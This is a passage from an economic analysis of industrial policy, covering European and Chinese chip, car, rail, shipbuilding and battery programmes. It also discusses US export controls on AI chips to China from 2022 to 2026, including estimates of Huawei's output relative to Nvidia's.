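European chipmakers were also behind in the early 1980s, when they supplied only about 30 per cent of their own market. The European Community responded with ESPRIT, a joint research programme in information technology that began in 1984. Twelve large electronics companies, including Siemens and Philips, mostly designed the programme and received more than 80 per cent of the first contracts. Officials rejected hardly any projects in the first phase.

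ESPRIT did not achieve its goal in chips. Phenomenal World attributes this to the influence of established firms, which received money with few conditions and often chose projects that followed the market. In 1985, for example, Siemens and Philips began a separate state-backed project to make a type of memory chip that other companies were mass-producing by the next year. Funding rules also discouraged firms from working with the American and Japanese leaders. Siemens left a later European programme to accept an offer from IBM and Toshiba to develop a more advanced chip together. Some of these projects did benefit European firms, three of which (STMicroelectronics, Infineon and NXP) are still significant chipmakers.

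The influence of established firms cannot be the whole explanation, because Japan's joint research and Sematech also relied on large, established companies. Europe and Taiwan differed more clearly in their access to leading technology. Taiwan paid foreigners to teach it a process that already worked, while Europe tried to catch up mainly through its own firms. But the two programmes had different aims and starting points, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered most.

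### How much chipmakers learn, and from whom

Economists have measured learning in the chip industry in more detail than in almost any other. Irwin and Klenow used quarterly figures for every company that sold memory chips on the open market from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations. They defined a firm's experience as

E = Q(own) + a × Q(home rivals) + b × Q(foreign rivals)

where each Q is the total number of chips of that generation produced so far. If a and b are zero, firms learn only from their own production. If both are 1, a rival's chip teaches a firm as much as one of its own.

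Costs fell by an average of 20 per cent each time experience doubled. Both a and b were about 0.3, so a firm learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip a rival made, and the rival's nationality made no clear difference. Adding a steady time trend hardly changed the average learning rate, but it made the rates for some generations implausibly low or high. The average is therefore more reliable than the rate for any one generation.

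Suppose a leading firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals 90 million, and that a and b are both 0.3. The leader's experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 37 million. If it doubles its cumulative output while its rivals produce nothing more, its costs fall by only about 7 per cent, because most of its experience comes from others. A newcomer that has made 1 million chips has costs only about 6 per cent above the leader's. If firms learned only from their own production, the newcomer's costs would be about twice the leader's.

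Goldberg and colleagues studied foundries from 2004 to 2019, using about 17,000 survey responses from fabless firms about the prices they paid. They estimated the learning rate under three definitions of experience.

| What counts as experience | Fall in cost per doubling | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
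| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

The first estimate is low because prices follow a different path for later entrants. Taiwan and Japan charged high prices for a new technology at first and then cut them quickly, while China entered later at a lower price that fell only slowly. If foundries learned only from their own output, this slow decline would suggest that Chinese foundries learned very little. The pattern makes more sense if they had already benefited from Taiwanese and Japanese experience. In the full model, a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount made abroad, but foreign output is often more than seven times as large.

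Government subsidies in the early years of production could also make a follower's first prices unusually low. The model accounts only for subsidies that stay the same over time. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this explanation out, but they found the same pattern in other follower countries, which makes subsidies less likely to be the whole explanation. Their data identify foundries only by country, so they treat each country as a single firm and, unlike Irwin and Klenow, cannot compare spillovers within a country with those between countries.

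Neither study shows how the knowledge spreads. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that much of it spreads through customers and equipment suppliers. A fabless firm that has worked out a design with one foundry can take what it learned to another. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing circuits, can improve a machine while working with TSMC and then sell the better version to TSMC's competitors. Licences, joint research and engineers who change jobs could also spread knowledge.

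### Why this weakens the case for national protection

Chip firms already take into account that producing more now lowers their own future costs. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that Taiwanese prices would have been about 9 per cent higher if foundries had ignored this effect. The case for public support therefore rests on spillovers to other firms. In this industry many of those spillovers go abroad, so a country that subsidises its chipmakers pays the full cost but shares the benefit with foreign competitors.

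Melitz's model excludes spillovers from abroad, but Irwin and Klenow found that in memory chips, spillovers between countries were about as strong as those within them. A newcomer therefore needs less protection than it would if it learned only from its own output. Apart from learning, governments may want a domestic industry for security, because so much of the world's chip production is in Taiwan. This is one reason for the American CHIPS Act and Japan's support for the chipmaker Rapidus.

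### When firms or governments withhold knowledge

Companies and governments can choose to stop these spillovers. Japanese firms shared much less technology with Korean firms than American firms did, because they expected the Koreans to become competitors. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai made 22 technology agreements with foreign companies, mostly American, between 1983 and 1985. They also bought American firms for access to their engineers.

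Sematech tried to keep knowledge among its members. At first, equipment makers that developed a product with its help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Non-members and the equipment makers objected strongly, and Sematech suspended the rule in 1991. A supplier that withholds its best machines loses sales, so it has a reason to oppose such restrictions even when its customers or government want them.

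Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies during the Cold War, and the United States allowed its firms to share chip technology with them. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. The spillover estimates are also based on firms already in the market, most of which could buy foreign equipment or licences, so the estimates probably overstate what a country without that access could learn from foreign production.

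When foreigners withhold knowledge, a country has to gain the experience itself, which strengthens one argument for protection but also makes protection much more expensive. In the example above, a newcomer that could learn from its rivals had to cover a cost gap of about 6 per cent. One that learned only from its own production had costs more than double the leader's, which would make Bastable's test far harder to pass.

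## China's technology bargains and subsidies, 1950–2022

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could learn from the United States, but China's first large supplier of industrial know-how was the Soviet Union. The Soviets withdrew their experts in July 1960 and stopped sending machinery. By then some Chinese factories had received both machines and training, some only machines, and others neither, so economists can compare how the three groups fared.

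### Soviet machinery with and without training

China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in 1950 and later agreed on the heavy-industry developments known as the 156 Projects, of which China eventually built 139. Their total value was about 45 per cent of China's GDP in 1949. The Soviet Union gave no grants and lent only a tenth of what China had asked for. Steel took almost half of the investment. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses the steel industry's internal annual reports to follow all 304 of its new plants from 1949 to 2000.

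Each Chinese plant was a copy of a particular Soviet one. The plant was supposed to receive modern machinery, and experts who would spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians. But fires and railway accidents destroyed equipment, Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and the experts' interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The Chinese plants started up with old domestic equipment while they waited.

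Three of them, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to have the same blast furnace. A fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan before it left the Soviet Union. The experts reached China in 1958 and trained workers at Baotou, but had to go home before they got to Tangshan. An American specialist who visited in the early 1960s found systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet products "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of steel.

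When the Soviet Union withdrew, 98 plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery and 115 had received neither. The three groups had similar output, staff and planned delivery dates beforehand, and their output had been growing at similar rates. Giorcelli and Li's equation is

ln y(i,t) = α(i) + θ(t) + Σ β(τ) × Machinery(i) × Year(τ) + Σ γ(τ) × Training(i) × Year(τ) + ε(i,t)

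where y is the output of plant i in year t, and Year(τ) is 1 when the transfer happened, or should have happened, τ years earlier. Each β compares plants that got machinery with plants that got nothing, and each γ is the further effect of training. The other terms work as in Juhász's equation for France.

Machinery alone raised output by 12 per cent after seven years, but the effect then shrank and was indistinguishable from zero after 20 years. Plants that also had training produced 8 per cent more than the machinery-only plants after two years, 19 per cent more after 20 years and 49 per cent more after 40, an average gain of about 1 per cent a year. The estimates for productivity are almost the same as those for output, because the two groups used similar amounts of labour, coke and iron.

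The trained plants probably kept their lead because they could replace their Soviet machines when the machines became obsolete. They were more likely to adopt oxygen furnaces and continuous casting, two later steelmaking methods, while China was almost closed to foreign technology. They also opened their own training schools, which helped when the government shut many schools and universities during the Cultural Revolution. After China opened to trade in 1978, the trained plants exported 34 per cent more steel to Western countries than the machinery-only plants did.

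Managers in a planned economy had reasons to exaggerate, so their figures deserve some suspicion. But exaggeration would create a false effect only if trained plants exaggerated more, and the records of new technology come from different ministries. No plant received training without machinery, so the comparison can't show whether training alone would have been enough. All the plants were equally sheltered from imports until at least 1978, so the differences between them reflect access to know-how rather than protection.

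The comparison also doesn't show that the 156 Projects were worth their enormous cost. Firms that traded with the trained plants became more productive, but Stephan Heblich and colleagues, whom Giorcelli and Li cite, compared counties with and without the projects and found that the host counties suffered in the long run from depending too heavily on one kind of industry.

### Market access in exchange for technology

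In 1978 China made only about 2,600 passenger vehicles. Its government wanted foreign car makers to bring technology. The idea of a joint venture, a company co-owned by a foreign and a Chinese firm, came up that year in a meeting with a General Motors delegation. American Motors formed the first joint venture in cars in 1983, and Volkswagen followed in 1984.

These early ventures let foreign companies avoid a tariff of about 250 per cent. They mostly assembled kits of imported parts, so the tariff brought in factories but very little know-how. In 1994 the government banned kits, required research centres and local parts, and limited foreign ownership to half of each venture. It kept the ownership limit for car makers until 2022. Japan had acquired American chip know-how by buying licences while keeping foreign factories out, whereas China let foreign companies build factories but required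 them to share ownership.

Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, estimate how much this rule helped Chinese car makers. The details here come from their 2024 working paper. They looked at each car's strengths because comparing firms with and without foreign partners would not have been enough. The firms with partners were all state-owned, and most had made few cars of their own before the ventures began.

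BMW's joint venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) makes cars that use little fuel. If know-how passes between partners, Brilliance's own models should have unusually good engines and FAW's should be unusually economical. The researchers used surveys of car owners by the market-research firm J.D. Power, which cover nearly all models made in China from 2001 to 2014 and measure 19 aspects of quality. They subtracted each model's overall quality, and the average for that aspect among cars of the same type, which left the model's relative strengths. They then estimated

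D(i,k,t) = α + β₀J(j,k,t) + β₁J(j,k,t) × Partner(i,j) + ε(i,j,k,t)

where D is the relative strength of Chinese model i in aspect k, J is that of joint-venture model j, and Partner is 1 if the same Chinese firm is behind both. For cars of the same type, β₁ is about 0.098. If a joint venture's engines are better than its other features by one standard deviation, its Chinese partner's engines are better by about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with those of other Chinese makers. This is about a sixth of the resemblance between two models from the same joint venture.

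The resemblance grew over time. It also appeared in ventures formed before 2000, when the partners did not yet make the cars in question and so could not have been chosen for those cars' strengths. It held even between partners with factories in different provinces. The resemblance was no stronger for partnerships that more consumers knew about, so brand image is an unlikely explanation.

### How much the ownership rule added

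Partners' own models had 498 defects per 100 cars in 2001 and 375 fewer by 2014. Joint-venture models averaged 179 over the period, 319 fewer than the partners' models had in 2001. If the rule closed 9.8 per cent of that initial gap, it accounts for 31 of the 375, or 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement. This assumes that overall quality spread between partners as readily as particular strengths did, which can't be confirmed from the data.

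Chinese car makers without foreign partners also improved, cutting their defects per 100 cars from 348 in 2001–03 to 133 in 2014. The 2014 figure was 123 for Chinese makers with foreign partners and 95 for the joint ventures. In an earlier version of their study, Bai and colleagues concluded that the ownership rule was not the main reason Chinese cars improved. Their 2023 version estimated that the rule raised the Chinese partners' sales between 2007 and 2014 by only 0.9 to 3.9 per cent, compared with letting foreign firms invest freely.

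Workers who changed jobs seem to have carried much of the know-how. Among workers on LinkedIn who left a joint venture for a Chinese car maker, 27 per cent went to the venture's own partner, about three times the share expected if they had moved at random. Bai and colleagues estimate that these moves account for about a third of the extra resemblance between partners, and shared parts suppliers for about a seventh. These estimates are only suggestive, because the LinkedIn and supplier records are incomplete and firms that were already becoming more alike may have exchanged more workers. Patents played almost no part, as only 27 of the 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving the Chinese car industry came from a joint venture.

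Workers and suppliers also carried knowledge to firms with no foreign partner. Bai and colleagues deliberately leave out these wider benefits, so their 8.3 per cent measures what shared ownership added beyond the presence of foreign factories. That presence may have mattered far more. *How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?* (Ma and Zhang, 2025) uses a model built from patent records to estimate that China would own 30 per cent fewer ideas without multinational production and the knowledge that spreads from it. However, foreign companies might have brought better technology if they had been able to own their Chinese factories outright, an effect Bai and colleagues do not estimate.

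### High-speed rail and complaints of forced transfer

The government drove a harder bargain in high-speed rail, where it controlled the customer as well as access to the market. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes a plan approved in 2004 to import advanced trains, design and build more of them jointly with the foreign makers, and then develop a Chinese brand. Kawasaki, Siemens, Alstom and Bombardier had to work with Chinese manufacturers to bid in the tenders of 2004 to 2006. The Chinese firms later redesigned the licensed trains, and by 2009 domestic manufacturers had about 85 per cent of the Chinese market.

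That share is weak evidence of competitiveness, because a state buyer can choose domestic trains regardless of price. Rhodium Group also counts high-speed rail among the industries in which Chinese firms now compete globally, which is better evidence. China already had train factories and engineers who could use the designs, and it was about to build a very large network. Few countries could offer foreign firms enough orders to persuade them to teach a future rival.

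Foreign companies have long complained that such bargains amount to coercion. World trade rules forbid governments from openly demanding technology in return for market access, so China relied mainly on ownership limits. In a 2018 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, which Bai and colleagues cite, 21 per cent of 434 companies said they had faced pressure to transfer technology. The share was 44 per cent in aerospace and 41 per cent in chemicals. The US Trade Representative made the ownership rules a central part of its case against China that year, and the Trump administration cited forced transfer as a reason for its tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods.

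In the bargains' defence, companies could refuse them, and many accepted because they expected to profit. Joint ventures dominated the Chinese car market for years. But a company that refused could not keep its technology scarce if a competitor accepted. China gained from making the four train makers compete, and they would have been in a much stronger position if they had negotiated together.

### Shipbuilding

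China's shipyards made less than 10 per cent of the world's ships around 2000. In its five-year plan for 2006–10, the government named shipbuilding a strategic industry. Yards received cheap land, loans and steel, and their customers received credit. China soon became the largest producer and met its output targets for 2010 and 2015 several years early.

Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated the cost of China's support for shipbuilding and how the industry would have developed without it. Nobody publishes figures for the subsidies, so they inferred them from the behaviour of individual shipyards. If a yard builds ships, expands or opens when prices and its known costs would not justify it, the model treats the difference as a subsidy. The estimate could therefore include anything else that lowered Chinese costs after 2005. They then simulated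 the industry with and without the support.

The Chinese government spent an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) on shipbuilding subsidies between 2006 and 2013, equal to nearly half the industry's revenue. The subsidies are estimated to have raised China's share of the market from 29 to 42 per cent, with about 70 per cent of the extra output replacing ships that Japanese and Korean yards would have built. By the same estimates, China's share would have risen well above its 2000 level even without the subsidies, so they explain only part of its rise.

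The next table shows how much the lifetime profits of Chinese shipyards rose for each 100 yuan of support. An unconditional cash gift of 100 yuan to existing yards would raise their profits by 100 yuan.

| Policy | Extra profit per 100 yuan |
|---|---|
| All subsidies, as actually used | 18 |
| Only subsidies for opening new yards | 32 |
| Only subsidies for production | 50 |
| Only subsidies for investment | 74 |
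| Production and investment, in the 2006–08 boom | 38 |
| Production and investment, in the 2009–13 slump | 70 |
| Production and investment after 2013, all yards | 37 |
| Production and investment after 2013, the 56 most profitable yards | 71 |

Subsidies for new yards accounted for more than two-thirds of the money and were the most wasteful. They brought in small, high-cost firms that would otherwise have stayed out. From 2006 to 2013, 143 yards opened, compared with 64 in the simulation without subsidies. Investment support mostly went to efficient yards, which were the ones that wanted to expand. The subsidies also made one another less effective, because cheap land attracted weak firms and production support then kept them in business.

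The timing of subsidies mattered because yards were nearly full during the boom, when extra ships were expensive to build, and had idle docks in the slump. Yet the government had handed out 90 per cent of the money by 2008. In 2013 it began to favour firms on a "White List", but only 31 of the 56 it chose were among the 56 most profitable in the model. State-owned yards were over-represented on the list. In other simulations, fixed-term support did better than permanent support, and the best length was three to five years.

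The usual infant-industry argument does not fit this case, because Barwick and colleagues found no sign that a yard's costs fell with its own past production or with the industry's. This is probably because the technology for tankers and bulk carriers (ships that carry ore and grain) was decades old. Counting the gains of Chinese shipowners raises the return only from 18 to 24, so on these figures the policy clearly fails Bastable's test.

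Cheaper shipping could change that verdict. Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that the larger fleet lowered freight rates enough to add $144 billion a year to China's trade, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. Only part of that extra trade is a gain, since the goods still have to be made and paid for, but a gain of even 6 cents on each extra dollar would roughly cover the shortfall. The yards that build warships also expanded, which may have been part of the purpose.

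### Batteries and electric cars

Batteries and electric cars are the most successful of the industries China has promoted. Rhodium Group lists electric cars among the high-tech products in which Chinese companies are globally competitive. Its *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's control over batteries and magnets as a chokehold on foreign makers of robots and self-driving vehicles. As recently as January 2015, Chinese brands had a quarter of China's car market.

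According to Rhodium Group, Chinese firms advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market (often with state support) or had no established world leader. Electric cars met all of these conditions. The joint ventures had been meant to pass on foreign car makers' long experience with petrol engines, but that experience mattered much less for electric cars. Restrictions on foreign firms also helped. Rhodium Group's evidence doesn't separate the effects of the subsidies, the restrictions and the size of the market. The group also reports that China can now make more cars and batteries than its buyers can absorb, so part of this success may have been as wasteful as the new shipyards.

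### Made in China 2025

In 2015 the government announced Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to lead the world in ten advanced industries, including robots, aircraft, medical devices and electric vehicles. It set detailed targets for market share and self-sufficiency. Officials stopped using the name in 2018 after foreign protests but continued the policies. State investment through government-backed funds had risen more than fivefold by 2020, and tax breaks for innovation grew by nearly 29 per cent a year between 2018 and 2022.

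The plan achieved a good deal by its own measures. Rhodium Group found that newer Chinese firms took market share from established foreign ones in every targeted industry, and that China depended on imports for fewer products than ten years before. China still relied on foreign companies for commercial aircraft, high-end machine tools, many modern drugs and the most advanced chips. Imports fell partly because China pressed foreign companies to produce there, so higher local content did not always mean that Chinese firms had mastered the technology.

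Studies of individual firms are much less favourable. Branstetter and Li (2022) compared companies in targeted industries with others listed on China's stock markets. The targeted firms seemed to receive more subsidies for innovation, but there was little evidence that their productivity, patents or profits improved. In a column on the research, Branstetter and Li report that targeted firms spent a larger share of their income on research, but that productivity showed little change. According to a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, the published version of the study covers 1,657 manufacturers, and China's total spending on industrial policy is an estimated 1.7 to 5 per cent of GDP.

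Another study by Branstetter and his co-authors suggests that the money often went to the wrong firms. Between 2007 and 2018, less productive listed companies received more subsidies, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Researchers found similar misallocation in South Korea's heavy-industry drive. Officials may have been rescuing firms already in trouble, which would make the subsidies look more harmful than they were. But even subsidies labelled for research or new equipment brought no visible gain in productivity. Subsidies did raise employment, which local officials may have wanted more.

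Support can also weaken the link between a firm's circumstances and its decisions. In *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well smaller technology companies' mix of capital and labour suited their regions. A firm that needs expensive machinery, for instance, fits better where capital is plentiful. Normally, each standard deviation of better fit went with about 9 per cent more patent applications. In the targeted industries this advantage disappeared after the plan began, as banks lent more to firms there. The change was clear only in 2015 and 2016, and it doesn't show that these firms invented less overall, since it measures only how much fit mattered.

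Some Chinese subsidies have worked well. Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025) found in *Gains from Targeting?* that a programme subsidising capital-goods imports raised investment and improved firms' performance, especially where firms had trouble borrowing. Like South Korea's duty exemptions, the programme made foreign machinery cheaper. Firms also could not easily fake these purchases, whereas officials can find it hard to tell whether a research grant has produced any research.

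### Why the measures disagree

Subsidised firms can gain market share while their productivity stays flat, because a subsidy lets them cut prices and hire more people without getting better at production. The firm-level studies would also miss some real gains. They cover listed firms, and many of the newer companies that took market share were probably not yet listed. They measure direct grants, which exclude cheap loans, land and protected markets, and comparing listed firms with one another cannot show a benefit that reached all of them. Learning can also take a long time to show, as it did among South Korea's subsidised firms.

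Economy-wide figures also leave the effect of industrial policy unclear. Rhodium Group reports that China's productivity growth has stagnated over the past decade, and that local governments wasted a great deal on duplicate projects. Industrial policy probably contributed to the stagnation, but other factors that slowed the economy in those years may have too.

Welfare is another measure, which counts what everyone paid and received. In shipbuilding, shipowners around the world gained about 290 billion yuan from lower prices up to 2013, and Chinese yards earned an extra 153 billion before the costs of investment and entry. Japanese and Korean yards lost 144 billion. The combined gain of about 300 billion was less than half of what the Chinese government spent, although the new yards would keep producing after 2013. Most of the benefit from cheaper ships also went abroad, since Chinese shipowners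 placed less than a tenth of the orders. By this measure the policy was a bad investment, even though it was highly effective in the sense that Juhász and colleagues use the word.

A government may accept such a loss to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. A calculation of profits and prices omits the value of being able to keep factories running after a supplier stops selling, as the Soviet Union did in 1960. This argument is strong for goods that China needs and few countries can supply, such as the most advanced chips, but weak for merchant ships, because China exported more than 80 per cent of those it built.

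## Export controls and China's AI chips, 2022–2026

In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. Chinese companies had relied mainly on chips from the American company Nvidia. The ban sheltered Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor, but it also denied them foreign machinery, components and advice. Chinese cotton mills had been in a similar position during the First World War, when British yarn and spinning machines both stopped arriving.

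### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. Its 2022 rule covered chips above certain performance levels, so Nvidia designed slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. BIS tightened the limits in 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 790,000 A800s and H800s in China and projected 1.9 million of the newer models by the end of 2025. In those years the controls lowered the quality of the American chips China could buy much more than the quantity.

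Other controls limited what Chinese chipmakers could buy or learn. The 2022 rule barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese firms make advanced chips, which closed off a source of tacit knowledge. The Dutch government did not let ASML sell China its most advanced machines for printing circuits. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data.

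President Trump's administration then changed course several times. In April 2025 it blocked exports of the H20 to China. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argued that this might buy time but could not replace investment in talent and research. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August agreed to license sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Critics cited by The Cipher Brief warned that American companies might be financing the Chinese AI that would replace them.

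Beijing did not simply accept the offer. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

Chinese companies could also legally rent banned chips in data centres outside China. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), a US agency began to map these rentals after the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, put the compute that China rents abroad at the equivalent of 1 million H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

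In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop this, and it took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that a licence is now required for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

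Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks put loans for related data centres on hold. They add that a gap remains because Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

### How a foreign ban can act like a tariff

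For a Chinese buyer, an American export ban works much like a Chinese import ban. The foreign chip disappears from the market, so a Chinese producer can charge more for a worse chip than it could if the two were competing.

Figures from Epoch AI, a research group, allow a rough estimate of how much protection this gives to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and can do 13,500 trillion simple calculations a second. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does 2,000 trillion, and Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000. A dollar therefore buys 3.4 times as much calculation from Nvidia. For tasks limited by calculation speed, China would need a tariff of about 240 per cent on the B300 to make the two chips equal value for money. For tasks limited by the speed of memory, it might need no tariff, because both chips move the same amount of data per dollar. Nvidia's better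 software also gives it an advantage in both kinds of task.

Beijing can set its own tariffs, but Washington controls this protection and reduces it whenever it licenses exports, as it did for the H20 and H200. Beijing then created its own barrier by discouraging purchases of these chips, which suggests that Chinese officials wanted to keep the home market for Chinese chips.

The controls also make Chinese chips more expensive to produce, much as Brazil's content rules did for its computers. Suppose a Chinese AI chip would sell for 100 under open trade and its memory and other inputs would cost 60, leaving 40 for its maker. A ban on foreign chips lets the maker charge 150. But if a ban on foreign memory and machinery raises the cost of the inputs to 120, only 30 is left. The maker then keeps 10 less per chip than under open trade, even though its customers pay 50 percent more.

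### China's response

China's main effort to build a chip industry began well before the 2022 controls. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, China set up its first state chip fund in 2014, with $26.1 billion and the aim of leading the world in every part of the industry by 2030. The government added a second fund in 2019 and a third, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), in 2024. The controls may well explain why China later put in more money, but not why it started.

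The export controls probably had a larger effect on buyers. In late 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The second order protects toolmakers at the expense of chipmakers, who may have to accept worse machines.

Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before the new controls took effect, according to Epoch AI. Huawei got around earlier controls by buying roughly $500 million of processor wafers from Taiwan's TSMC through another company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) described stored processors as an important source of supply and memory as the main bottleneck.

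China also obtained finished chips through smuggling. Nanos and colleagues, who work for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Their stronger evidence is the price of servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia, which averages $350,000 to $450,000 each. They say only AI servers cost that much, and they put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They also cite public trade records, in which China's server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's server exports to China. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it was first shipped, and the category includes ordinary servers.

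Enforcement has been weak. City Journal notes that the hardware seized in one typical smuggling case is worth more than BIS spends on enforcement in a year. American Action Forum adds that officials cannot track chips on a large scale, and that looser rules in allied countries let foreign companies replace American suppliers.

### Output, memory, yields and lithography in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia's output will rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also less powerful. Its 2026 output is estimated to be equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. This puts Huawei's total computing power at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most about 6 per cent given the uncertainty in the estimates.

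Even this overstates what China can make by itself. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of where the memory in Huawei's 2026 chips comes from. The exact split is uncertain, and the figures for smuggling are especially speculative.

| Source of memory | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile, and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
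| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six has high-bandwidth memory made in China, and the stockpile is likely to run out in 2026. Huawei's future output therefore depends largely on CXMT, China's biggest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the wafers it devotes to this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

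Huawei's main manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which can print the finest circuits in a single exposure. Instead, it prints each fine pattern in several steps on older machines, which is slower, costlier and riskier. It reached a 7-nanometre-class process this way in 2022 (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes), sooner than experts had thought possible. SMIC's best process in mass production still fits only half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres by 2030, and China to have no EUV machines of its own until after that. *Securing the AGI Laurel* had reported that Huawei hoped to use its own EUV machine in volume production by 2027.

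SMIC does not publish its yields, but Huawei's designs suggest that they are a problem. If defects fall at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−dA)

where A is the processor's area and d is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI uses an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's phone processors work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. That implies a d of 0.0026. Huawei's 2025 AI chip contained two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, and at this defect rate only 18 per cent of them would work. Its 2026 chip has two of about 400, of which 35 per cent would work.

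The smaller design doubles the share of silicon that Huawei can use, but each chip contains less silicon. This probably explains why Huawei planned a next chip less powerful than its best existing one, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted. TSMC had made many of the processors in the earlier chip, while the new one depends much more on SMIC, and this move to domestic production meant lower performance.

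### Is the gap closing?

The answer depends on what is measured. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the ratio of Nvidia's output of compute to Huawei's would be

(Nvidia's usable memory / Huawei's) × (Nvidia's compute per gigabyte / Huawei's)

Epoch AI's central estimates are as follows.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of usable memory | 73 | 11 |
| Ratio of compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
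| Ratio of total compute | about 200 | about 100 |

China is catching up fast in the quantity of memory, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which cancels most of the gain. Nvidia's B300 does nearly 7 times as much calculation as Huawei's 2026 chip, and Nvidia's lead will grow to about 17.5 times in 2027. On this measure, Huawei's domestic position relative to Nvidia will improve even as its chips fall further behind. Its actual output, as a share of Nvidia's, could even fall from nearly 4 per cent in 2026 to about 1 per cent in 2028 if nothing replaces the stockpile, smuggled memory and slower memory.

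Smuggled memory would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would be only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic projection for 2030, which assumes much faster growth in Chinese memory production, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That would be a large increase, but it is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

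In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia in both performance and output until 2030. Brazil's protected computers were typically three to five years behind in the 1980s, although they, like Huawei's chips, were improving quickly.

Estimates of the total compute gap between the two countries are smaller, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1, and Dan Wang's Freedom Frequency essay *America and China* puts it at about 7 to 1. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to compare single sites and found that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

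| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, forecast for the end of 2025 | Number of AI chips in each country | 3 times |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Compute in each country | 7 times |
| Parrack, October 2026 | AI compute in each country | 9 times |
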